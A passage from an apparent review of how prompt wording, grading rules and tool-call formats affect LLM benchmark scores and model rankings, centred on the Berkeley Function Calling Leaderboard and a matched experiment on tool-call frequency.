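On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the conventional grader counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years". The MATH grader recognises equivalent expressions, and its rankings were already stable without a judge. (Some of the MATH templates share the same text and differ only in their examples, so this was a weaker test of wording.)

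This is good evidence that rigid grading inflated the earlier figures, but some of the problem remains. The correlation on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, was only 0.50 among the four open models. Adding three commercial models raised it to 0.90, probably because a large gap between two groups of models is easy to preserve. Average scores can also stay stable while individual answers change. When people checked 50 questions per benchmark, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on only 73% of the questions, and on 52% for GPQA Diamond. The changes mostly cancelled out in the average, but they might not for an agent, whose later steps depend on one particular answer.

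Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, paraphrased the questions themselves and tested 34 models. Scores fell significantly, but the rankings were fairly stable. The models' average scores ranged from 24%, about what guessing would give, to 87%, and rankings are easier to preserve across such a wide range than among models with similar scores.

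### Judges are sensitive too

Hua and colleagues checked that a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge, but did not reword the judge's prompt. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026), Subasic, Levert and colleagues took established judge prompts, had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each, and used five models as judges on 12 datasets.

Fleiss' kappa, the paper's measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Judges that received the same prompt five times reached 0.89. When the prompt was paraphrased, the average across types of judgement was 0.40 according to the paper's main table, but 0.24 according to its text. People who worked from the same paraphrases reached 0.80, but that comparison is rough because the paper describes the human figures as normalised.

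Rewording the judge's prompt also changed which model ranked first. On questions from SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark, GPT-4o ranked from first to third among four models depending on the wording, and Qwen3.6-Plus ranked from first to last. But on one set of dialogue ratings, the ranking never changed.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hua's judge only decided whether an answer matched a reference, while Subasic's correctness judge scored answers from 1 to 5. Fleiss' kappa treats a change from 4 to 5 as a full disagreement, so a five-point scale offers many more ways to disagree. Agreement also depended on the judge model. On correctness, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reached a kappa of 0.85, close to the level for repeated prompts, while a Qwen3 model reached only 0.20. A model-based judge can therefore remove most of the sensitivity that a rigid grader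 creates, but only if someone has also tested the wording of its prompt. Agent benchmarks such as τ-bench partly avoid this problem by checking a database.

### How the Berkeley leaderboard scores a call

The standard test of single tool calls is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe as a test of calls in several programming languages. Each test item pairs a user's request with descriptions of one or more functions. For most single-turn items, the scorer converts the call into a syntax tree instead of running it. The tree is a structured representation of code that separates the function's name from its arguments. The scorer then checks the name, the arguments and their types, and compares each value with a list of accepted ones. The spelling of a value can therefore affect the result, although spacing doesn't.

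In the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, the scorer instead checks the state of a simulated system, such as a set of files, after every turn. In the "hallucination" part, most items offer only irrelevant tools, and the model passes if it makes no call. A model that can't call tools at all therefore does very well there. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that Minerva-7B scored 0% on the other three parts and 99.9% on this one. Its overall score was 25.0%, higher than the 22.5% of deepseek-moe-16b-chat, which got some calls right.

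Version 4, which Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the leaderboard, announced in July 2025, added a test of format sensitivity. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* page lists it as the third part of the new version, after web search and memory. But it doesn't affect the total. According to EvalScope, a separate software package that runs the benchmark, the formula is

overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × hallucination

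Here "agentic" covers web search and memory, "live" means single-turn requests that users contributed, and "non-live" means single-turn requests that experts wrote. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* page lists 5,106 test items in 22 subsets. None of the subsets tests format sensitivity, so a model could rank first even if it failed badly whenever the format changed.

### Native mode and prompt mode

The leaderboard can test a model with native tool calling, marked "FC" after the model's name, or in prompt mode, where the tool descriptions and calls are ordinary text. The same model can score very differently in the two modes, as *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B* shows for GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model.

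| GPT-5 nano, score (%) | Native mode | Prompt mode |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, expert-written | 65.4 | 76.7 |
| Single-turn, user-contributed | 66.8 | 63.6 |
| Multi-turn | 37.0 | 0.8 |
| Hallucination | 88.5 | 45.4 |
| Overall | 64.4 | 46.6 |

Part of the difference comes from how readily the model calls a tool. In native mode, GPT-5 nano sometimes solved simple mathematics problems itself, and the scorer marked those answers wrong because they contained no call. The prompt-mode results suggest that the model called tools more readily in that mode. It did better on the expert-written requests, which all need a call, but it also called irrelevant tools more than half the time.

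Training also affects how well a model handles a format. In *MCPVerse* (2025), a benchmark of real tools, switching Claude 4 Sonnet from native to prompt-based tool calling lowered its score from 62.3% to 35.6% with a small set of tools and from 62.4% to 15.1% with a large one.

The benchmark's explanation is that the prompt's text format didn't match the one Claude was trained on. Claude made up tool results at a rate above 70%, even though the prompt told it not to. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much weaker model on these tasks, gained one or two points from prompt mode. Other small models also tend to do better in prompt mode, including Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B on the Berkeley leaderboard. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) reports that small reasoning models choose tools more accurately from plain instructions.

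For models that support both native and prompt modes, *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B* ran both and published the better result. It lists both results only for GPT-5 nano. With standard errors of about 0.7 points, choosing the better of two runs would raise the overall score through luck alone by at most 0.4 points on average. The larger problem is that the table compares some models in native mode with others in prompt mode, and models that support only one mode had only one chance.

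The mode can also change how much a prompting method seems to help. *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates* (2025) tested chain-of-thought prompting with GPT-4o on an earlier version of the leaderboard. The score rose by 4.0 points in native mode (from 74.8% to 78.8%) and by 0.2 points in prompt mode (from 78.5% to 78.7%). The native runs are labelled as producing only the call, so it isn't clear where any extra reasoning took place.

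### Calls that a program cannot read

A tool call can fail because the program can't read it, the model chose the wrong tool, or an argument has the wrong value. Many scorers give zero in all three cases. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), for example, counts both a syntax error and a wrong argument as a failed item. But the three failures have different causes, and a change of wording can produce one without affecting the others.

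The clearest recent case of an unreadable call comes from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which ran one of its models through Ollama, a program for running models on local computers. Sixty-four attempts ended because the model's last reply contained no call that Ollama recognised. In 60 of them, that reply was a tool call written with different tags and often cut short. The model used a readable format in 202 of its 277 replies, so it was evidently able to write one. *AGIBenchmark* keeps the low scores, with the caveat that they mainly measure how well the model's format fits this version of Ollama.

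Similar faults affected the Berkeley results in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B*. Because of a known problem with its output format, gpt-oss-20b scored zero on every task that needed several calls at once, which lowered its score on expert-written requests to 33.8%. It scored 73.6% on user-contributed requests, where such tasks are rare.

In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) deliberately varied the notation. Most tools use JSON, a text format for structured data that relies on braces and quotation marks. Two newer notations, TOON and TRON, aim to express the same data in fewer tokens. TOON replaces most punctuation with indentation and tables, while TRON defines a repeated structure once and refers to it by name. The researchers tested five configurations of open models on four benchmarks, all in prompt mode, because native interfaces accept calls only in JSON.

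When the models had to write their calls in the new notations, accuracy fell to nearly zero in most cases on Berkeley tasks that need several calls at once. Kutschka and Geiger think the models had seen too few parallel calls in notations other than JSON. In pilot runs, they tried putting TOON inside a labelled line, like the "Action Input" line in some ReAct prompts, and the models went back to writing JSON there. A ReAct prompt can therefore interfere with a call's notation as well as add thoughts.

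In a separate experiment, only the tool descriptions and results used the new notations, and the models still wrote their calls in JSON. With TOON, Mistral-Small-24B fell from 89% to 53% on the expert-written Berkeley requests. Since the format of its calls hadn't changed, the model probably misread the descriptions. Yet on another benchmark, MCPToolBenchPP, the same model gained 13 points with TOON and 17 with TRON. Kutschka and Geiger hypothesize that the shorter descriptions contained less distracting clutter. Qwen3-32B lost an average of 14 points with TRON when the model's built-in reasoning was off, so their description of TRON as a drop-in replacement for JSON is too generous.

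### The wrong tool

A model chooses a tool mainly from the tool's description, which may not reflect how well the tool works. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) edited tool descriptions without changing the tools. Some edits made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use a tool up to ten times as often as the same tool with its original description. Most of the tests used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were included to check larger models.

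These are changes in tool use, not in accuracy. The model's choice may not matter if two tools do the same job, but if only one is suitable, a persuasive description of the other can cause a failure. In either case, a method's baseline differs between two scaffolds that have the same tools but describe them differently.

Adding tools also makes it harder to choose the right one. *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) tested two separate changes to 200 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. The first added tools related to the correct one, raising the average number of tools from 2.7 to 5.6. The second kept the original tools but used a Llama model to rephrase the request. Results for six of the nine models are below.

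| Calls marked correct (%) | Original | More tools | Rephrased request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 92.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97.5 | 96.5 | 85.0 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5 | 87.0 | 77.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 89.0 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 87.0 | 76.5 |
| o1-mini | 90.5 | 88.5 | 77.0 |

The extra tools lowered scores by 1 to 7.5 points. In 23% to 56% of the resulting failures, depending on the model, the agent chose the wrong function. When the user asked for Manchester United's position in the Premier League, for example, one agent called a new function that returns the whole league table instead of the original one that looks up a single team. Incorrect syntax caused a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's failures and a third of o1-mini's, but none of the failures by the Llama, Qwen and Claude models.

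### The right tool with a rejected value

Rephrasing the request lowered scores more, by 7 to 17.5 points, but much of this drop was probably due to scoring errors. For example, one request asked about humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the scorer accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the location. The rephrased request said "Miami,FL", so the models filled in "Miami, FL". The scorer marked the call wrong because that was not one of the accepted answers.

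Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70% to 90% of errors on rephrased requests were mismatched values, and they blame most of these on the scorer. The results for Llama 3.1 70B, which failed 35 of the 200 rephrased requests, are compatible with that explanation. If the scorer was wrong to reject every mismatched value, only about 4 to 10 of those failures were real, compared with 7 failures on the original wording. But a mismatched value can also be a real mistake, such as a wrong date or amount, and they don't report how many were. Scoring the same calls again with a longer list of accepted values would show this.

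The rephrased requests were also scored against accepted values written to fit the original requests, so any rephrasing of a name or place put the models at a disadvantage. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest comparing meanings instead of exact text. That would help with cases like Miami, but if a language model compares the meanings, the wording of its prompt could also affect the score.

### From one call to a long task

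High scores on single calls are a poor guide to performance on longer tasks. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B* reports that Llama-3.1-8B scored 85.2% and Qwen3-8B 84.2% on expert-written single-turn requests, but only 7.4% and 30.8% on multi-turn tasks. The two models ran in different modes, which may account for part of the gap between their multi-turn scores. GPT-5 nano is a more direct example, because it succeeded at almost no multi-turn tasks in the same mode that gave it an 11-point lead on expert-written single-turn requests. Patil and colleagues (2025) also found that models did well on single calls but still struggled with memory and long sequences of decisions.

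Small differences in accuracy per call can grow over many steps. If a task needs n correct calls and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing it is pⁿ. With 20 calls, 97% accuracy per call gives a 54% chance of success and 95% accuracy gives 36%, so a two-point difference on a one-step test becomes an 18-point difference in task completion.

Real agents don't follow this formula exactly. An agent that sees an error message can try again, so a failed call does less harm. But failures caused by wording may not be independent. If a prompt leads a model to write one kind of call in a format the program can't read, the model may make the same mistake each time it tries again, and a task that needs that kind of call will then fail however many steps are allowed.

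Recovering from an unreadable call also takes extra tokens, which a one-step test can't measure. In Kutschka and Geiger's multi-turn tasks, each unreadable call led to another round of reasoning. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B used 8% more tokens when it wrote its calls in TOON than in JSON, and 11% more in TRON, averaged over the four benchmarks. These shorter notations are meant to save tokens, and they often did on single-turn tasks.

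One-step tests also leave out most of what ReAct prompting is meant to improve, because the agent never has to respond to a result. Wording that has no effect on the first call could still change how the agent responds to a failed search ten steps later. Any effect on the first call may also not matter if the agent later corrects the call.

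## A matched experiment on wording, tools and model comparisons

Tests of single calls mostly measure whether a model writes the right call, but an agent must also decide whether to call a tool at all. If that decision depends on the wording of the question, two models can swap places in a ranking even though the tool would have given both the right answer. In October 2026, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski published an experiment on this problem. Before reading the results, they wrote down a prediction that tools would halve the effect of wording on every comparison between two models, but tools increased the effect for many comparisons.

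### Models, questions and wordings

The six main models are open and fairly small: Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B from Alibaba, Phi-4 from Microsoft, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Gemma-3-12B from Google, and Mistral-Small-24B. Each model always picked the most probable token, and Qwen3-8B ran with its thinking mode off. The questions came from five domains.

| Domain | Questions | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 504 multiple-choice, such as how many rings a molecule has | One for each property, which returns the answer |
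| Graphs | 504 multiple-choice, such as how many edges a small network has | One for each type of question, which returns the answer or the facts that settle it |
| Music | 361 multiple-choice, about written scores | Count bars, read the key and time signatures; sometimes wrong |
| Tables | 500 numeric, about company finances | Look up rows and columns, calculate |
| Mathematics | 336 numeric | A calculator and an equation solver |

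Each domain had five wordings. In the molecules domain, one ends with "Reply with a single letter" and another with "Output just the letter of the best candidate", and some put the question before the molecule while others put it after. The wordings resemble what five developers might write independently, and none of them mentions tools. A fixed tool description, printed before the wording, explains how to write a call. But taken literally, four of the five multiple-choice wordings rule out a tool call, because they ask for a letter and nothing else.

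Most items also appeared in several notations. For example, a molecule could appear under its chemical name or in one of three codes. The tools always read the same standard form, so a tool's result for a given question never depended on the notation or the wording.

### The matched conditions

An agent differs from the same model without tools in several ways, including how the program reads the answer and whether the model writes anything before answering. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski separated these differences by running the same questions and wordings under a series of conditions.

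| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| First-token answer | The program takes whichever option letter the model rates most probable as its first token |
| Answer line | The program adds "ANSWER:" after the prompt and reads the letter or number there |
| Reasoning | The model writes freely before the answer line |
| Report supplied | The prompt already contains the tool's result, and the model makes no call |
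| Tool loop | The model can write up to six calls as plain text and read the results |
| Empty tools | The same loop, but every tool returns "no information" |
| Native tool calling | The same tools, with native calls instead of plain-text ones |

The supplied-report condition puts the tool result in the prompt, to separate the effect of having the information from the effect of having to ask for it. If the comparison between two models is stable in this condition but not when they have to fetch the result, the instability comes from the fetching. The empty-tools condition keeps the tool-calling loop but returns no information. This control is imperfect, since a model that gets nothing back may call again or stop at a different point. The supplied-report condition exists only for the multiple-choice domains, because no single tool result answers a table or mathematics question.

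### Wording spread

For two models a and b, let D(w) be a's accuracy minus b's under wording w. The wording spread of the pair is

S = (largest D(w)) − (smallest D(w))

over the five wordings. If a beats b by six points under every wording, the spread is zero, even if some wordings make both models much worse. The spread measures the stability of the comparison, not of either model.

The six models form 15 pairs, and the researchers calculated each pair's spread separately for each notation. This gave 60 comparisons for molecules, 45 each for graphs, music and tables, and 15 for mathematics. The researchers treated spreads below five points as zero when interpreting the results.

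### How call frequency enters the score

Call frequency, c, is the share of attempts in which the model calls at least one tool. Let a₁ be its accuracy in those attempts and a₀ its accuracy in the rest. Then

accuracy = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀)

This identity holds for any model under any wording. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model is right 98% of the time when it calls the tool (a₁ = 0.98) and 50% of the time when it doesn't (a₀ = 0.50). If the wording leads it to call the tool in 95% of attempts, its accuracy is 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.956. If the wording leads it to call in 55%, its accuracy is 0.764. A rival that scores 0.86 under both wordings loses by 9.6 points under the first and wins by 9.6 under the second. The pair's spread is 19.2 points, even though the first model reads the tool's results equally well under both wordings.

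a₁ − a₀ doesn't measure the causal effect of a tool call, because the two accuracies come from different attempts. A model that called the tool only on hard questions could have a low a₁ even if the tool helped.

### Accuracy with and without tools

| Average accuracy of the six models (%) | Molecules | Graphs | Music | Tables | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer line | 46 | 77 | 42 | 51 | 29 |
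| Reasoning | 53 | 88 | 43 | 70 | 77 |
| Tool loop | 92 | 94 | 55 | 53 | 68 |
| Empty tools | 44 | 75 | 42 | 45 | 65 |

Compared with the answer line, the tool loop raised every model's accuracy by 23 to 56 points in molecules, 11 to 24 on graphs and 10 to 15 in music. On graphs, reasoning alone produced most of that gain, and the tools added only 2 to 8 points more. With empty tools, accuracy fell to roughly the answer-line level in all three domains, so the gains came from the information rather than the loop.

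In tables, all six models did worse with tools than with reasoning, by 4 to 33 points. In mathematics, four of the six lost accuracy, and the other two stayed within a point of their reasoning score. Llama-3.1-8B lost the most, dropping from 55% to 22% in tables and from 56% to 30% in mathematics. The models could already do much of this work through written reasoning, and the tool loop added new ways to fail. In music, the key-finding tool was right on only 63% of the questions about keys, and having the tools lowered accuracy on those questions by 4 to 10 points.

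### Comparisons became less stable

For molecules, the median spread was 17 points with the tool loop and 2 points with the report supplied. The next table shows how many comparisons had a statistically detectable change in spread.

| Comparisons that widened / narrowed | Molecules (60) | Graphs (45) | Music (45) | Tables (45) | Mathematics (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool loop, against reasoning | 37 / 2 | 12 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 15 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
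| Tool loop, against report supplied | 54 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 22 / 0 | – | – |
| Report supplied, against answer line | 0 / 21 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 0 | – | – |
| Empty tools, against reasoning | 1 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 32 / 0 | 5 / 0 |

Compared with reasoning, the tool loop widened the gap in 37 of the 60 molecule comparisons and narrowed it in two. The median increase was 12 points for molecules and between 3 and 8 points in the other domains. Variation between runs can't explain the molecule result, since the smallest detected increase there was 9 points, and repeating full runs of multiple-choice questions changed each pair's spread by at most 1.9 points.

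Some pairs of models reversed order, meaning that one model led by more than five points under one wording and trailed by more than five under another. This happened in 4 of 15 pairs in molecules, 4 in music and 2 in mathematics, but never with the answer line or with reasoning alone. The reversals mostly matter to people who care about the ranking itself. Someone who picked the best model under one wording and then used it under the other four would have lost an average of three points of accuracy in music and less than one elsewhere.

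The way the program read the answer also had an effect, as in earlier studies of format. On graphs without tools, the median spread was 25 points with first-token answers and 5 with an answer line.

### The decision to call

In molecules, each model was right in 97% to 100% of the attempts in which it called a tool, whatever the wording, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on how often it called one. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 98% and 100% with the loop. Phi-4 called a tool in only half of its attempts and scored 75%. The identity implies that it was right in about 50% of the attempts without a call, close to its 52% on the answer line, so it doesn't seem to have been skipping the tool on questions it could already answer.

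To measure how much of the instability comes from call frequency, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split each model's change in accuracy under a wording into two parts. With a bar for the average over all five wordings, the call-frequency part is

½ (c − c̄) × [(a₁ − a₀) + (ā₁ − ā₀)]

or the change in call frequency multiplied by the typical advantage of calling. Everything else, such as a change in how well the model uses the results, goes into the remainder. They then calculated how much of the movement in the difference between two models went along with the call-frequency part. The share was 94% in molecules, 75% on graphs and 57% in music, but only 6% in tables and 7% in mathematics.

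The same pattern appears in individual questions. Four models' tool-call rates on molecule questions varied by more than ten percentage points across wordings. On questions where one of these models called a tool under some wordings but not others, its answer also switched between right and wrong about 60% of the time. On questions where its decision to call never changed, its answer switched between 0.5% and 28% of the time.

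Supplying the report removed the problem. The spread was no wider than with the answer line in any of the 150 multiple-choice comparisons. Molecules left little room for a spread, since every model scored at least 98% with the report, but the spread didn't widen in music either, where the models only reached 57% to 60%. The researchers also replaced roughly a quarter of the graph and molecule reports with wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by up to 26 points but didn't widen the spread in any of 105 comparisons. This check is less informative than it looks, because the same questions had wrong reports under every wording, and a model that copies the report will be equally wrong each time. Still, an agent has to copy the report once it has called one of these tools, and the models did so consistently.

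### Interventions on the loop

If uneven tool calling causes the instability, making a model call the tool every time should remove it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried several ways to do this. Most of the tests used three models, which give 12 molecule comparisons. Each cell below shows the gap between a model's highest and lowest call frequency across the wordings, with its average call frequency in brackets. Descriptions B and C are two rewrites of the tool description.

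| Molecules (%) | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons wider than with answer line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop | 43 (84) | 27 (50) | 22 (89) | 10 of 12 |
| Description B | 7 (97) | 6 (94) | 0 (100) | 0 of 12 |
| Description C | 34 (88) | 30 (64) | 11 (98) | 9 of 12 |
| No-call answer refused once | 1 (99) | 14 (77) | 21 (91) | 1 of 12 |
| Output clause removed | 35 (83) | 21 (68) | 8 (95) | 7 of 12 |
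| Half the reports wrong | 42 (84) | 25 (49) | 23 (89) | 0 of 12 |

Native tool calling worked best on molecules. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B called tools in almost every attempt under every wording, and the number of widened comparisons fell from 10 of 12 to none. For the same models, it fell from 4 of 9 to 1 on graphs and from 6 of 9 to none on music.

Description B did as well as native calling without any change to the interface. It brought all three models to an average call frequency of at least 94%. Description C barely helped, so changing the description is not enough by itself. Moving the original description into the system message made Qwen3-8B call the tool under every molecule wording, but it increased Llama-3.1-8B's range from 22 points to 52. A developer who tested that change only on Qwen would have recommended a prompt that makes Llama much less predictable.

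The most direct intervention was the refusal, in which the program refused an answer once if the model hadn't called a tool, then let it try again. This stabilised Qwen3-8B's calling almost completely and Phi-4's partly. Llama-3.1-8B often answered again without a call, and its range in molecules hardly changed, although its range on graphs fell from 69 points to 12. Only one molecule comparison stayed detectably wider than with the answer line, but that doesn't show that the refusal fixed all three models.

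When the output clause was removed, every wording ended with the same sentence instead of its own request for a letter. This cut Llama-3.1-8B's range on graphs from 69 points to 9 but had little effect on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. The most extreme case was Qwen2.5-72B, a larger and older model that the researchers added. It called a tool in at most 3% of attempts under the wording that ends "Respond with only the option letter", compared with at least 61% under the others. Without the clause, it called a tool in every attempt.

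Qwen2.5-72B followed the instruction in the sentence, so it is hard to call that a failure. The wordings are equivalent only when no tools are available. A benchmark that adds tools to old multiple-choice prompts can easily contain the same conflict. Conflicting instructions don't explain everything, though, because the gap stayed wider in 7 of the 12 molecule comparisons after the clause was removed.

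Making some of the tool's reports wrong also tests the explanation, because it makes calls less useful without changing how often the models make them. With 10%, 30% and 50% of the reports wrong, call frequencies stayed the same, and the number of widened comparisons fell from 10 to 8, 6 and 0. The identity predicts this. In the invented example, making half the reports wrong lowers a₁ from 0.98 to about 0.49, nearly the same as a₀. Calling the tool then gives almost no benefit, so the comparison stays stable however often the models call it. Empty tools probably widened only one molecule comparison for the same reason.

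Neither the token limit nor the sampling method explains the variation in call frequency for the models tested. Some of the missed calls in molecules came in attempts that ran out of tokens, like the one in which Qwen3-8B counted atoms in prose. But with four times the token limit, almost no attempts ran out, and the call frequencies of Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 varied as much as before. Qwen3-8B's range was also almost the same when sampling with some randomness (40 points) as when always taking the most probable token (43 points).

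The models also differed in which wordings produced the most tool calls. Rankings of the five wordings hardly agreed from one model to the next (Kendall's W was at most 0.13), so dropping the worst wording for one model would have left the others' problems in place.

### Where call frequency explains little

Tables and mathematics need a different explanation, which the experiment only partly provides. Empty tools widened 32 of the 45 table comparisons, more than twice as many as working tools did, so much of the instability there comes from the loop itself. In 17% to 68% of table attempts, four of the models kept calling the empty tools until they had used all six calls. Excluding attempts that ended this way or contained an invalid call removed about half of the widening in tables but none in mathematics. The rest could come from which questions the model calls a tool for, which values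 it looks up, or how it uses them.

Native calling reduced the number of widened comparisons in tables from 6 of 9 to 4, but increased it in mathematics from 0 of 3 to 2. All 4 in tables involved Mistral-Small-24B, whose call frequency ranged from 28% to 90% depending on the wording. Both in mathematics involved Qwen3-8B, whose call frequency was fairly steady in the plain-text loop but ranged from 24% to 84% with native calling. These results are probably more relevant to current agents than the molecule results are, since most agents now use native calling and few tools return the finished answer.

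### How far the result reaches

The main mechanism depends heavily on tools that answer the question directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed all but two graph tools, one that lists a node's neighbours and one that checks for an edge between two nodes. The loop then widened the gap in none of the nine comparisons among three models, down from four with the full set of tools. Accuracy also fell, by 10 points for Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 and by 22 for Llama-3.1-8B. When an agent has to search, choose arguments and combine partial results, a₁ and a₀ can't separate all the ways it can fail.

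The counts of widened comparisons are also weaker evidence than they appear. The same six models appear in all 15 pairs, and each pair appears in several notations, so the 60 comparisons are far from independent. Every widened comparison on graphs included Llama-3.1-8B, and every one in mathematics included Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers call their tests exploratory and base their conclusions about size on the raw differences and the interventions. That seems right, because an intervention that stops a model's tool calling from varying and also removes the widening is much better evidence than another significant comparison.

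Five wordings is a very small sample, and the published intervals account for the sampling of questions but not of wordings. When the researchers accounted for both, only 6 of the 37 widened molecule comparisons still had an interval above zero. But when they wrote five more wordings for three of the models, two of the three pairs changed order again in molecules under the new wordings alone. With all ten wordings, the typical spread in molecules was nearly three times as large as with five, compared with 1.12 times for the answer line. A range can only grow as wordings are added, so the size of a spread is hard to interpret without the number of wordings. The five domains also don't show how common the problem is, because all except music had to show some sensitivity to wording in a pilot test to be included.

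Larger models aren't consistently less sensitive to wording. In the Qwen3 family, models with 14 billion parameters or more called a tool under nearly every wording in the multiple-choice domains, while the 4B and 8B models often didn't. But the 72B model from the previous generation varied more than any of them. Built-in reasoning could also affect tool use. Qwen3-8B called a tool in 12% of molecule attempts with its thinking mode on, compared with 84% with it off, although it had only 2,048 tokens to think with and often ran out. None of the six models is close to the current frontier, and nobody has run the same set of conditions on one that is.

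### System prompts and call rates

The wordings in this experiment never mention tools. Other work from 2026 varies the prompt's guidance on tool use, which should change how often the model calls tools. If it makes fewer calls, it matters whether the ones it drops were unnecessary.

Sun and colleagues compared five plain instructions, ranging from mandatory tool use to none, in addition to the reasoning prompts that made some models stop calling tools. Telling Qwen3-14B to use tools "only if necessary" reduced its calls by less than 2%. Telling it that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly cut its calls by more than half and its accuracy by 16 points. The same instruction cut Llama-3.3-70B's calls by about a fifth, and its accuracy rose by about a point. Qwen3-14B therefore leads Llama-3.3-70B by more than ten points without this instruction and trails by seven with it. On Qwen3-4B,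 the instruction lowered accuracy by 17 points on easy tasks for every call per task it saved, and by 42 points on hard tasks, where the model needed the tool.

Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, distinguished needless calls, made when no suitable tool was available, from missed calls, where the model needed a tool but didn't use it. They tested three styles of system prompt on Qwen3-4B: a terse guarded one, a neutral one, and an emphatic one that spells out when the model must not call a tool.

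| Qwen3-4B (%) | Needless calls | Missed calls | Needless calls, thinking on | Missed calls, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 34.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 15.7 |
| Neutral | 29.7 | 17.3 | 0.7 | 19.1 |
| Emphatic | 26.0 | 13.8 | 0.4 | 20.2 |

The guarded prompt produced the fewest missed calls and the most needless ones. The emphatic prompt produced fewer of both errors than the neutral one, so changing the wording doesn't always trade one error for the other. Turning on thinking had a bigger effect than any change of style. It nearly eliminated needless calls but increased missed ones, most of all with the guarded prompt.

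*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how removing parts of a coding agent's prompt changed the probability that Qwen3-8B would begin its reply with a tool call. With the full prompt, the probability was 85% for a neutral request and 0.4% for one that asked the model to discuss or explore the code. Without the template that shows the format of a call, it dropped to practically zero for both requests. With the template alone, and no role instructions or tool descriptions, it was above 99% for both. So the format template created the tendency to call, and the tool descriptions helped the model distinguish between the requests.

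Gong and colleagues' best-known example is that changing "write" to "discuss" in a request can change whether the model calls a tool. They kept only pairs of requests where this happened, so the example can't show how common it is. The new wording also changes the meaning of the request, since someone who asks to discuss a function may not want the model to run anything. The template result is more useful for comparing agents, because two scaffolds with identical tools and tasks can differ in their template text.

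Part of the effect of the tool descriptions came from their length, since replacing them with other text of the same length preserved some of the difference between requests. But length doesn't explain every effect of a system prompt. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen3-4B's score on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks from 22.9% to 37.5% by adding instructions. Including the original prompt twice gave 23.6%.

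Models differ in how readily they call tools when a neutral prompt leaves the choice to them, so using the same neutral prompt doesn't make a comparison fair. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) told five models that they could use tools but didn't have to. Qwen3-4B called a tool on 7% of questions and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 83%. On questions about obscure facts, Qwen3-4B almost never searched and got 29% right. When the researchers kept the prompt the same but adjusted the model's internal activations so that it searched about once per question, it got 56% right. Its score under the neutral prompt alone would have greatly understated how well it could use search.

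Most of this evidence comes from open models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, but larger models also respond to the system prompt. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with system prompts that were neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. The share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied across these prompts by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

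## Paraphrase tests on whole agent tasks

Developers write system prompts, but users write the requests, and two users who want the same thing rarely use the same words. Tests of single calls don't show how much those differences in wording affect performance over a whole task.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that need web browsing, file reading or code, and its grader compares a short answer with the correct one. The second is the airline half of τ-bench, cut down to the 26 tasks without known errors.

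Each agent tried each task five times with the original wording. GPT-4o also wrote five paraphrases of each task in a "naturalistic" style, which imitates how people type, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. For τ-bench, the model playing the customer received instructions to keep up a matching style for the rest of the conversation. Prompt robustness is then

R = min(accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on original wording, 1)

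so an agent that scores 60% on the original tasks and 54% on the paraphrases gets 0.9.

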